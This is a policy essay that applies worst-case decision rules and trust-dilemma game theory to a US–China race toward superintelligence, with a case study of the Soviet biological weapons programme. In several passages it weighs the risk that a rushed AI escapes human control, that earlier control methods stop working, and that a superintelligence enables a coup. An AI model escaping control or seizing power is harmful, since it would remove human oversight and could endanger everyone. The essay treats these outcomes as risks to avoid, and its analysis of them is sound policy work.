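The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a general rule. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (Harsanyi 1975) describes a New Yorker who has to choose between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and dying is worse than having a poor job, so someone who followed the rule would have to stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross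 a street. Harsanyi objected mainly that the rule makes people's behaviour "wholly dependent on some highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies".

Harsanyi conceded that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but thought this happened only when expected value would recommend much the same thing. Sunstein replies that objections like Harsanyi's assume people can assign probabilities, which they can't do under true Knightian uncertainty. But Sunstein also thinks that complete ignorance is rare. Officials can often say that a chance lies between, for instance, 1% and 5%, even if they can't say where in that range. If the whole range is low, Harsanyi's objection may still succeed.

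A planner who has only a range of probabilities can still be pessimistic, by deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Buchak (2023) calls this ambiguity aversion in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. Suppose intelligence agencies can say only that the chance of a secret sprint is between 5% and 40%. A planner who assumes 40% is taking the most pessimistic view the evidence allows, but still does best by preparing, which has an expected score of 63, compared with 60 for holding back and 52 for racing. With these scores, the planner would race only if the top of the range were above 71%.

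Expected value also has a weakness, because a very small chance of a very large loss can dominate the calculation. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) discusses a story in which a mugger promises Pascal an astronomical reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but he multiplies the tiny probability by the huge reward and hands the wallet over. A strategist who treats defeat by China as an unlimited loss can be misled in the same way by a very small chance of defeat.

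Russell also gives a reason to expect estimates of very small chances to be too high on average. Suppose the true chance is 0.1%, and a planner is equally likely to estimate it correctly, ten times too low or ten times too high. The average estimate is then 0.37%, nearly four times the true figure. Planners can correct for this, but a large enough loss will still outweigh any fixed correction. They also need to cap the size of the loss they assume, or ignore losses whose probability falls below some threshold.

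### The one percent doctrine

The best-known recent example of worst-case planning comes from Dick Cheney, the US vice-president under George W. Bush. In November 2001 Cheney learned that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist a month before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty". Jeremy Waldron discusses the remark in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008), a review for the London Review of Books.

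Cheney's rule differs slightly from maximin because it ignores chances below 1%. At 1% or above, it has the same effect. Suppose a response would cost half as much as the damage from the attack it is meant to prevent. If the attack were certain, the response would prevent twice as much damage as it cost. If the chance were 1%, the response would cost 50 times the damage it could be expected to prevent. Officials facing a hundred unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, would have to treat all of them as certain, although on average only one would be real.

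Waldron applies the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Few people who sincerely thought Saddam Hussein might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance as low as 1%, so by Cheney's standard the United States had to act. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis died, and the occupation left the United States unable to use its army against the next 1% threat. Waldron criticizes the doctrine for leaving out the catastrophes that a response might cause.

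Iraq isn't a clean test of the rule. Waldron also thinks that some officials lied about the weapons and really wanted to make an example of a defiant government, so they might have gone to war whatever rule they used. A supporter of Cheney could add that nobody knows which attacks other precautions prevented. But Waldron's criticism doesn't depend on how Iraq turned out, because a planner who treats one danger as certain still has to decide how to treat the dangers of the response.

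### Racing has catastrophic worst cases too

An AI race creates dangers as serious as the one it is meant to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the race may trigger a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI. They consider any analysis that leaves out loss of control "drastically incomplete". Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that builds it.

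Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk of losing control of it than someone who doesn't, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Such a system would do more damage if it escaped. It would also be more likely to escape, because only very fast progress could put one system so far ahead, and its makers would have had little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Methods that worked on weaker systems might have stopped working.

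Their argument about power at home is similar. If superintelligence lets one country dominate all the others, it also gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage over everyone else in that country. The controller might be a company, a project leader or part of the security services, and a coup would become much easier. A race makes this worse because the project has to move quickly and in secret. An American planner who assumes the worst about Chinese leaders but trusts future American ones to behave well applies the rule only to foreigners.

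Racing therefore fails Rawls's third condition, since the option that maximin is supposed to recommend also has unbearable results. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) raises a similar objection to using Rawls's argument in climate policy. The argument suits a choice between a possible catastrophe and a fairly cheap way to avoid it, but some measures against climate change may themselves carry catastrophic risks.

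Racing probably fails the second condition as well, because most people would care more than a little about the difference between a tense world in which both sides race and a safe one in which neither does.

Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because both acting and not acting carry risks and the principle forbids both. The usual answer, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that such principles apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answer works for a government deciding whether to ban a suspect chemical, but it helps much less with superintelligence, where both choices could end in disaster.

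In the first table, racing had the best worst score because the table left out loss of control. Suppose that AI built in a rush might escape, and that this also scores 0. The worst score for racing then falls from 40 to 0. Either preparing or holding back can also end at 0, because the rival's rushed system might escape. All three options now have the same worst score, so maximin gives no reason to race.

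Racing becomes the worst choice under minimax regret. If the rival is holding back and a rushed system would escape, a government that races gets 0 when it could have had 100, a regret of 100. The largest regret is still 15 for preparing and 40 for holding back.

Racing still has the higher expected value in some cases. If the chance of a rival sprint is 80%, racing beats preparing as long as a rushed system has less than a 15% chance of escaping. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that many people who expect the first developer to dominate also see a significant chance of catastrophe. It quotes Amodei putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. His estimate covers more than loss of control and wasn't made for a race, so a planner can't simply put it into the calculation. But it suggests a 15% chance is well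 within the range that informed people take seriously.

Maximin has another odd consequence when a precaution might not work. In one of Hansson's examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a lake is dying and nobody knows why. A chemical treatment might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake dies anyway, the treatment will have made things worse, so maximin requires leaving the lake alone. In general, maximin rules out any precaution that has a downside and might fail completely.

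A country that races may still lose, and it would then suffer the defeat as well as the loss of the resources it spent on racing. A strict maximin planner who took this possibility seriously would have a reason not to race, even if superintelligence were certain to stay under control.

### A 10% danger against a 20% danger

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much depends on treating the two dangers in the same way. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build the system, it sees a 20% chance that China will. Katzke and Futerman assume that China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and that American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad.

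Katzke and Futerman use an example in which the United States faces a 10% chance of catastrophe if it builds the AI and a 20% chance if it holds back. A government that weighs probabilities would therefore build it, even though doing so endangers humanity. They use the example to show that a state might take such a risk because it sees a more likely threat to its own survival.

The result changes if the planner assumes a danger is certain. The table gives the chance of catastrophe from building, then the chance from holding back.

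| | Chinese danger at its estimated 20% | Chinese danger treated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of control at its estimated 10%** | 10% against 20%: build | 10% against 100%: build |
| **Loss of control treated as certain** | 100% against 20%: hold back | 100% against 100%: no difference |

Cheney's doctrine leads to the bottom right cell, since the probability of each danger is well above 1%. The planner then expects disaster whether or not they build, so they have no reason to prefer building.

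People who use worst-case reasoning to argue for a race are usually in the top right cell. They assume the worst about China but give loss of control its estimated probability, or ignore it. A planner who did this would build even if the chance of losing control were 90%, because that is still less than the 100% chance they assign to China building. A planner who assumed the worst only about loss of control would hold back even if China were 90% likely to build. Neither has a reason to treat the two dangers differently, unless one is worse or more likely.

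### Whether domination is worse or likelier than losing control

Some people think that permanent domination by a foreign dictatorship would be worse than losing control of AI, even if losing control meant extinction. They could use maximin to justify building, because the worst result of building would be extinction and the worst result of holding back would be domination. But this argument works only if building guarantees that China won't win. If America might build and still lose, domination is the worst result of both choices.

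Many people would consider human extinction worse than a rival's victory. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. When he heard the suggestion that a test might burn up the atmosphere, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Governments have a selfish reason to agree, since no state survives human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models loss of control as a harm to both the developer and its rival, and this harm can be larger than everything a safe winner would gain.

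Such a ranking can change the answer in the 10% and 20% example. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control if it built the system. Holding back then means a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance that it dominates, while building means a 10% chance that America loses control. Holding back is better if domination is less than about 44% as bad as losing control. If China's chance of losing control were 30%, that threshold would fall to about 29%. Someone could therefore accept all of Katzke and Futerman's probabilities and still decide not to build.

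Another possible reply is that domination is more likely than loss of control. If this is true, it is a good reason to fear domination more, but it is an argument from probability, so a planner who makes it can't also say that the evidence about China's chips, spending and intentions doesn't matter.

The strongest reply in favor of racing is that someone will probably build superintelligence anyway. If so, America can't avoid the risk of losing control by holding back, and might reduce it by getting there first and being more careful. This can matter a great deal if America weighs outcomes by their probability, but it changes nothing under maximin, because the worst case is then the same whatever America does.

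Suppose China will build superintelligence whatever America does, and the first to finish either loses control of it or dominates. If America develops its system carefully, it has a 50% chance of finishing first. America then has a 10% chance of losing control if it wins, and China has a 30% chance if it wins. If America races, its chance of losing control if it wins doubles to 20%. Its chance of finishing first rises to 70% if China carries on as before, but only to 55% if China speeds up in response, which would also raise China's chance of losing control to 40%.

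| American choice | Loss of control by either side | Chinese domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Race, and China doesn't speed up | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Race, and China speeds up | 29% | 27% | 56% |

If China doesn't react, racing raises the chance that somebody loses control of AI by three percentage points and lowers the chance of Chinese domination by 14. Most people would accept that tradeoff. If China does react, racing raises the first risk by nine points and lowers the second by eight, which is worse overall for anyone who thinks losing control is at least as bad as domination. The table leaves out war and tyranny at home, both of which a race could make more likely.

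### The version of the argument that survives

A government can still have good reason to prepare for a rival gaining a decisive advantage, even if it thinks this unlikely. A 2% chance of permanent domination is worth a lot of money to prevent, and a planner who distrusts that estimate may reasonably assume a higher one. Sunstein goes further. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, and he accepts that people may then take too many precautions.

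Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and following the rule doesn't mean giving up too much. Better security at a laboratory could meet that test because its worst result is mostly wasted money and slower research, while racing fails it because its worst result may be the end of humanity.

The case for racing therefore has to be based on probabilities, and it has to count loss of control, war and tyranny at home among the risks of racing. A planner can be pessimistic about the rival only if they are equally pessimistic about the race. Calling defeat an unlimited loss doesn't justify racing, since extinction can just as reasonably be called one. If both losses are unlimited and equally bad, the planner should choose the option with the lowest total chance of defeat or extinction.

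Advocates of racing can still justify it, but only with evidence that the rival is likely to build superintelligence, that racing would greatly improve the chance of beating the rival to it, and that the extra speed would add little danger. The second claim depends heavily on how the rival responds.

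## What worst-case assumptions do to restraint agreements

A government that sees no good case for racing may still refuse to sign an agreement to slow down, because its rival could sign and then cheat. How confident it needs to be that the rival will comply depends on how much it would lose by trusting a rival that cheats and how much it would lose by distrusting one that would comply. A planner who assumes the rival will cheat, whatever the evidence, considers only the first loss.

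### How much trust an agreement needs

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back, and each decides in private whether to comply or race. Game theorists use four letters for what a state can get:

- **R** if both comply
- **T** if it cheats and the rival complies
- **P** if both race
- **S** if it complies and the rival cheats

Let q be the probability that the rival complies. Complying then has an expected payoff of qR + (1 − q)S, and racing has an expected payoff of qT + (1 − q)P. Complying is at least as good as racing when

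q(R − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S).

If R is greater than T and P is greater than S, this becomes

q ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival complying at which the state does better by complying too. P − S is what the state loses by trusting a cheat, since it could also have raced. R − T is what it loses by racing against a partner that would have kept its word. The state needs to be 50% sure that its rival will comply if the two losses are equal, and 90% sure if the first is nine times the second.

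The formula applies only to a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, and no amount of trust is enough to justify complying. At the other extreme, R is greater than T and being cheated is no worse than racing, so the state should comply even if it is certain that the rival will cheat.

Each state has its own threshold for how sure it must be that the other will comply, and an agreement must meet both thresholds. If one state needs to be 10% sure and the other 90%, the agreement depends on reassuring the second.

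### When higher stakes call for more trust

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a table. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, one state gets 2 and the other 0.

The table doesn't show whose payoff comes first. By convention, the first number belongs to the player whose choices label the rows. Then a state that cooperates alone would get 2 and the state that cheats it would get 0, so cooperating would be the better choice whatever the rival did. But according to the text, if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. The table fits the text only if the column player's payoff comes first.

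On that reading, R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0. The threshold is 1/(1 + 8), or one ninth, so a state with these payoffs should comply even if it thinks its rival is 80% likely to cheat.

An advocate of racing would reject these numbers because they make being cheated only one point worse than racing. Someone who expects the cheat to gain a decisive strategic advantage would put S far lower. The second and third rows below illustrate this with different, invented payoffs.

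| | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Being cheated is a disaster | 10 | 2 | 1 | −90 | 92% |
| Being cheated and racing are equally disastrous | 10 | 2 | −90 | −90 | 0% |

In the second row, the state needs to be almost certain that its rival will comply. In the third, it has nothing to lose by complying, perhaps because a race would end in war or loss of control. The stakes are enormous in both rows, so their size alone doesn't determine how much trust the state needs. That depends on how much worse it is to be cheated than to race, compared with what the state would give up by racing against an honest partner.

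Katzke and Futerman claim that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens. They conclude that because a race would be so dangerous, verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. The threshold does fall if the gap widens because racing gets worse while being cheated stays just as bad, but it does not always fall. If P were −90 and S were −181, the gap would be 100 points instead of 9, but the threshold would rise from 11% to 92%.

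The distinction matters because many dangers of a race, including loss of control, also threaten a state that holds back while its rival cheats. If both states race, a second project could go wrong, both sides hurry more, and war probably becomes more likely. Only these extra dangers can bring P down towards S, so anyone arguing for a low threshold has to show that they are large.

The payoff for cheating alone, T, is also disputable. A T of 2 is reasonable if, as Katzke and Futerman assume, states don't seek expansion and even the winner of a race would be in danger. A government more confident of controlling superintelligence, or more eager to dominate, might put T at 9, which would make the threshold 50% even with S still at 0.

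Evidence about a rival's capability can also change the threshold. In the second row of the table, cheating is certain to bring disaster for the state that complied. Suppose instead that a rival starting from behind had only a 5% chance of turning its cheating into domination, and that if it failed, the honest state would be no worse off than in a race. The expected loss from being cheated would be 0.05 × 91, or about 4.6 points, and the threshold would fall from 92% to 36%. Someone can therefore be quite suspicious of China's promises and still favour an agreement, if they think China would have trouble overtaking the United States in secret.

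### Four tables that end in a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their prisoner's dilemma three times. First they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, arguing that a race would increase several independent risks, weaken safety research and leave societies less time to adapt. Then they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, and finally raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

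| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables | R | T | P | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: the case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Second: racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Third: a decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Fourth: cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The first revision makes the race less attractive but does not change any state's best choice, because a state still gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

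After the second revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing "is no longer the dominant strategy". They are right in the strict sense, because racing and holding back now do equally well against a rival that is certain to hold back. But racing is still never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. If the rival is 99% likely to hold back, for example, racing has an expected payoff of 2.98 and holding back 2.97. This assumes that holding back does not make the rival more likely to do the same, though they argue that it would.

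The fourth table solves this problem, because complying is better if the rival is at least one-third likely to comply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the extra two points by arguing that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks of AI, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. Their trust dilemma therefore depends on what cooperation would add. A sceptic could accept everything they say about the dangers of racing and the difficulty of domination but doubt that cooperation would achieve much, in which case the third table would still apply.

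The order of the payoffs makes the fourth table a trust dilemma, but it doesn't determine how much trust the states need. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1 instead of 5, the order would be the same and the threshold would be 91%. If mutual restraint were worth 102, the threshold would be 1%. A government can't use either paper's table to work out whether being 60% or 80% sure of China's restraint would be enough.

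Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also leave out of their tables the possibility that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage. Including it could push P below S, so a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were certain to race. They take no position on that case because they think no rival is certain to race whatever happens.

### A planner who assumes cheating

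A worst-case planner sets q, the probability that the rival complies, to zero. Complying then yields S, the payoff from being cheated, and racing yields P, the payoff when both sides race. If S is even slightly lower than P, the planner refuses to comply, however valuable mutual restraint would be. R (the payoff from mutual restraint) and T (the payoff from racing while the rival complies) no longer affect the decision.

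A planner who assumes the worst about rivals must reject every agreement that relies on any trust. The planner can still accept agreements that do no harm if the other side breaks them, such as the planned US–Chinese dialogue on AI, or a limit that would let a state catch up before a cheater gained much.

A merely pessimistic planner has more options. If the chance of Chinese compliance is between 60% and 95%, a pessimist would plan on 60%. That meets the threshold under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs and in the fourth table above, but it would not meet a threshold of 92%.

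The pessimist can also learn from inspections. Suppose an inspection detects cheating nine times out of ten and never gives a false alarm. A planner who starts out 50% sure that the rival is honest would be 91% sure after one clean inspection and 99% sure after two, if the inspections were independent. A planner who starts out certain that the rival is cheating stays certain after any number of clean inspections, because he concludes each time that the rival hid its cheating well.

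Worst-case planning can also undermine an agreement between governments that don't practise it. Suppose the American government would restrain itself only if it were at least 92% sure that China would comply. It believes that China prefers mutual restraint, but sees a 10% chance that worst-case planners make the decisions in Beijing. Those planners would race out of fear, so the American government can be at most 90% sure of Chinese compliance. It therefore races.

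The suspicion can be more indirect. The American government might see only a 5% chance that worst-case planners run China, plus another 5% chance that more moderate Chinese leaders would race because they suspected the Americans of worst-case planning. The total is still 10%, so the agreement fails, even though there may be no worst-case planners in either government. If the threshold were 11%, such suspicions would have to be nearly nine times as strong to make the agreement fail.

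Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They suggest that two states that knew each other to be rational might need little verification, because each would understand that the other had no reason to defect. But in a trust dilemma, a rational state has a reason to defect if it expects the other to do so. American leaders could know that Chinese leaders are rational without knowing what they expect Americans to do. Promises may not help much either. A promise can work by leaving a state worse off if it breaks its word, but Katzke and Futerman concede that no realistic commitment could change the payoffs enough when a state's survival is at stake.

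### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Soviet officials running a biological weapons programme assumed that the other side was cheating too, under a treaty with almost no means of checking. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain had proposed an international ban with on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed the inspections when they negotiated the final text, according to Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

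The Soviet Union had already decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention when it signed the treaty. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, later defected to the United States. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), describes a network of more than forty sites. According to a review of the memoir in The New York Review of Books, about 60,000 people were working on biological weapons by the time the Soviet Union collapsed.

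*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg held with former Soviet weapons scientists. All of the scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was cheating by still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to develop them too. Some found the briefings crude, but Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners might have believed them.

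Evidence that the United States had given up its biological weapons made little difference to Soviet suspicions. Journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. If a laboratory was empty, Soviet officials could claim that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. Anyone who believed this could not learn from inspecting the old sites whether the work had stopped.

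In *Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Soviet officials were convinced that the United States was cheating because they would have cheated in its place. Zilinskas gives a possible example, a 1970 article in an American army journal about weapons that might harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have assumed the same about the American one.

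In the late 1960s, the United States also ran a deception operation that gave the Soviet Union false evidence of a secret American biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The deception may have helped to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was violating a treaty it was in fact keeping.

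### How far fear explains the Soviet programme

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield calls this episode a "bioweapons gap" and compares it to the missile gap. He says the Soviet Union cheated at least partly because it wrongly expected the United States to cheat. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research gives this some support. They think the false belief may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

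The New York Review of Books takes almost the opposite view. It says Soviet leaders saw the treaty as an excellent chance to gain a monopoly on biological weapons, and told their scientists that the Americans were using it as cover for a programme of their own. Alibek's view is somewhere in between. He thinks the Soviet programme began out of fear, but that the most senior officials "must have known" after 1969 that there was no serious American programme. He believes they kept up the story to make the scientists feel that their work was urgent.

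Alibek was well placed to see how the story affected people like himself, but he was inferring what his superiors knew. Outside experts have also doubted some of the production figures in his memoir. Zilinskas agrees that senior intelligence officials would have known from their own sources that the Americans had stopped, but adds that they would not necessarily have told the officials below them. The people who approved the programme may therefore have believed something their own intelligence chiefs knew to be false.

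In Zilinskas's explanation of the decision, American cheating is a fairly small part. He lists six factors:

- The Soviet Union already had a programme to build on.
- It had a civilian biotechnology industry that could hide a new one.
- Leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering.
- The armed forces wanted whatever new technology the West had.
- Military planners thought the weapons might be useful in a war with the United States or China.
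- The government had a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

The supposed American threat mattered mainly as an argument that the scientists used. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the quickest way to get support was to promise weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would give nobody money for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nobody can confirm the remark, but most of the former weapons scientists that Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he did the most to win over the government.

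The claim may still have been important, because the older Soviet programme was in trouble. Some defence officials in the late 1960s thought the programme was useless compared with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. In Zilinskas's view, Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably told them that the Americans had lied and had moved their work elsewhere. Generals who wanted to close the programme would have found this very hard to disprove.

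Twenty years later, officials were still using the same argument. In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected former American weapons sites. His superior, Yury Kalinin, had told him to come back with evidence of an American programme "whatever you see there". At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, the delegates found dusty waste tanks and scientists doing research useful for organ transplants. One Soviet colonel stopped the bus to climb and check a water tower. Alibek came home convinced that the Americans had no programme, but Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary to the delegation's report claiming the visit had proved that they did. According to Alibek and Handelman, Kalinin wanted to persuade the new Russian government that it still needed Biopreparat.

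Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union cheated. If its leaders wanted a monopoly, T was greater than R, and no proof of American honesty would have persuaded them to comply. If they were mainly afraid, they were in a trust dilemma with q close to zero, and better inspections might have helped. Its leaders decided to cheat before the signing, which fits either reading, since a government can plan to exploit a treaty or expect the other side to exploit it.

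When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists how the Soviet Union would have used its biological weapons, a significant share named China as the target. The scientists lacked the clearance to see war plans, so they were partly guessing. But if they were right, perfect American compliance would have removed only one of the reasons for the programme.

The archives are still closed, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons. The most likely explanation is that fear of American cheating helped officials win support for the programme and recruit for it, but proof of American honesty would not have been enough to stop it. Belfield's comparison with the missile gap is therefore only partly right. American leaders of the late 1950s seem to have sincerely feared a Soviet lead, while some Soviet leaders may have known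 that the United States had given up its biological weapons.

The case is still a warning about worst-case planning, even if the fear was partly a pretence. If a government treats the possibility that a rival is cheating as reason enough to act, officials who want a new weapon for other reasons need only raise that possibility. A company that wants public money to race against China could do the same.

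### The fear can be correct

Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that the fear of cheating may still be correct. Distrust does harm when it makes an agreement impossible, but that harm isn't evidence that the rival would have complied. A government that correctly expects cheating avoids restraining itself while its rival breaks the agreement.

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention also supports worst-case assumptions. An American who assumed in 1975 that the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons would have been correct, even though, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American intelligence on the subject was meagre and often dubious during the 1970s. Alibek told PBS's *Plague War* that, as far as he knew, American and British intelligence agencies had been completely convinced that a Soviet programme existed, while some scientists who advised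 on the subject thought Moscow was observing the treaty.

Christopher Davis, who studied the Soviet programme for British defence intelligence, told PBS that the greatest danger was "going to sleep after you think you've written a piece of paper" that makes the problem go away. He added that many people had dismissed the idea that the Soviets had a programme because they believed the Americans had given up their own weapons as useless.

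A planner who took the Soviet Union at its word would have been wrong for about twenty years. The Soviet government admitted little even when other countries confronted it. In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally complained to Moscow. Alibek brought the Soviet reply to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "none of what is written here is true", according to University of Maryland slides (2013).

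This is a good reply to anyone who infers that a fear must be false because it makes cooperation impossible, and a good reason to put q below 100% for any secretive government. It does not justify setting q at zero, because the assumption that a rival is cheating can be wrong. The Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty, while Americans who assumed the same about the Soviet Union were right. One treaty can't establish how often states cheat.

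A correct suspicion also doesn't settle how to respond. The United States did not restart its offensive biological weapons programme, and seems to have lost little. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whose memorandum helped to prompt Nixon's decision, told PBS's *Plague War* that the American position rested on already having nuclear weapons that could destroy whole countries. He said that developing biological weapons would have shown other states how to make them more cheaply, so the United States was better off without them even if some states went ahead.

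For the United States, then, giving up biological weapons while the Soviets cheated was no worse than both sides keeping them, and possibly better. Its trust threshold was close to zero, and Nixon renounced the weapons without waiting for a treaty or proof of Soviet honesty. The convention survived enormous cheating partly because one of its two most powerful members would have given up the weapons anyway.

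An AI agreement might not have this advantage. If China broke one and came close to superintelligence, the United States might have nothing to protect it as nuclear weapons did in the 1970s. If American nuclear weapons would still deter China, as Fearon expects, then S is not far below P, and an agreement can make sense despite a good deal of suspicion. If superintelligence could defeat those weapons within months, S is very low, and the United States would need to be nearly certain that China would comply, unless a race would be almost as bad.

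## How preparing for a race can bring one about

A government considering a restraint agreement has to estimate the chance that its rival will hold back, but its own preparations can change that chance. If it prepares for the worst, it may frighten a rival that had no plan to race, and the rival's reaction then looks like proof that the rival had always planned to.

Suppose American officials fear a secret Chinese project and respond by pooling their country's computing power in a crash programme. Chinese officials can see the new data centres, but they can't tell whether the United States is acting out of fear or wants to dominate China, because it would build the same data centres either way. They raise their estimate of the American threat and start a crash programme too. American officials notice it and conclude that they were right to begin early. They can't observe what China would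 have done if they had held back, so they may never learn that their own programme caused China's.

The first programme alarms the rival more if the rival thinks a frightened but peaceful government would be unlikely to start one. Suppose Chinese officials see a 20% chance that the United States wants domination, and think that if it does, it is 90% likely to start a crash programme. If they think a United States that was merely frightened would be 60% likely to start one, seeing the programme raises their estimate that it wants domination from 20% to only 27%. If they think a frightened United States would be just 10% likely to start one, their estimate rises to 69%.

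American analysts in the early Cold War rarely considered that Soviet leaders might be afraid. Garthoff writes that they treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as "given". With few exceptions, they didn't ask whether Soviet leaders were reacting to American policy, or whether the analysts' own estimates might affect the threat by changing what the United States built. Garthoff thinks one reason was that they tended to see Soviet aims as mainly offensive. Analysts could not say plainly that Soviet leaders also worried about their own security until the late 1950s and early 1960s.

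The early estimates were also hard to disprove. From 1946 to 1952 analysts used worst-case assumptions to assess the Soviet ability to attack, usually for a date 18 months to two years away. As each date approached, they replaced it with a later one. In December 1950 they wrote that Moscow might already have decided on general war.

### An example in which racing makes defeat more likely

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the United States is choosing whether to race and cares only about avoiding defeat. If it holds back, its rival has a 20% chance of racing and, if it does, wins half the time. If the United States races, the rival is much more likely to race too, but wins only 30% of the time. The last two rows show the same choice if the planner assumes that the rival will race regardless.

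| American choice | Chance the rival races | Chance it then wins | Chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Race | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Hold back, rival certain to race | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Race, rival certain to race | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Racing improves the American odds in a race but makes a race far more likely, so it nearly triples the overall chance of defeat. A planner who assumes that the rival will race anyway compares 50% with 30% and decides to race. This assumption makes racing look better than it is, even though it sounds cautious, because it ignores how much racing raises the chance of a race.

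A planner who uses the earlier condition for preparing, r × p × L > C, can make the same mistake by assuming that their choice can only reduce p, the chance of the worst case. In the first two rows, racing raises that chance from 10% to 27%, so r, the fraction of the danger that racing removes, is −1.7. Because r is negative, no loss L, however large, would justify racing.

The worst-case planner can still reach the right answer. With these odds of winning, racing lowers the chance of defeat as long as it raises the rival's probability of racing by less than two-thirds, for example from 20% to no more than 33%. If the rival is more than 60% likely to race anyway, racing lowers the chance of defeat however strongly the rival reacts, because a two-thirds increase would take that probability above 100%. So an advocate of racing doesn't need to show that China is certain to race. However, the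 table leaves out the greater risk of losing control when both sides race.

### Whether the United States and China react to each other

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state that races makes its rivals substantially more likely to race, and that the case for racing could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". A racing state gives its rival a reason to fear being left behind. It may also convince the rival, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more confident that racing changes what rivals believe about their incentives than that it changes the incentives themselves.

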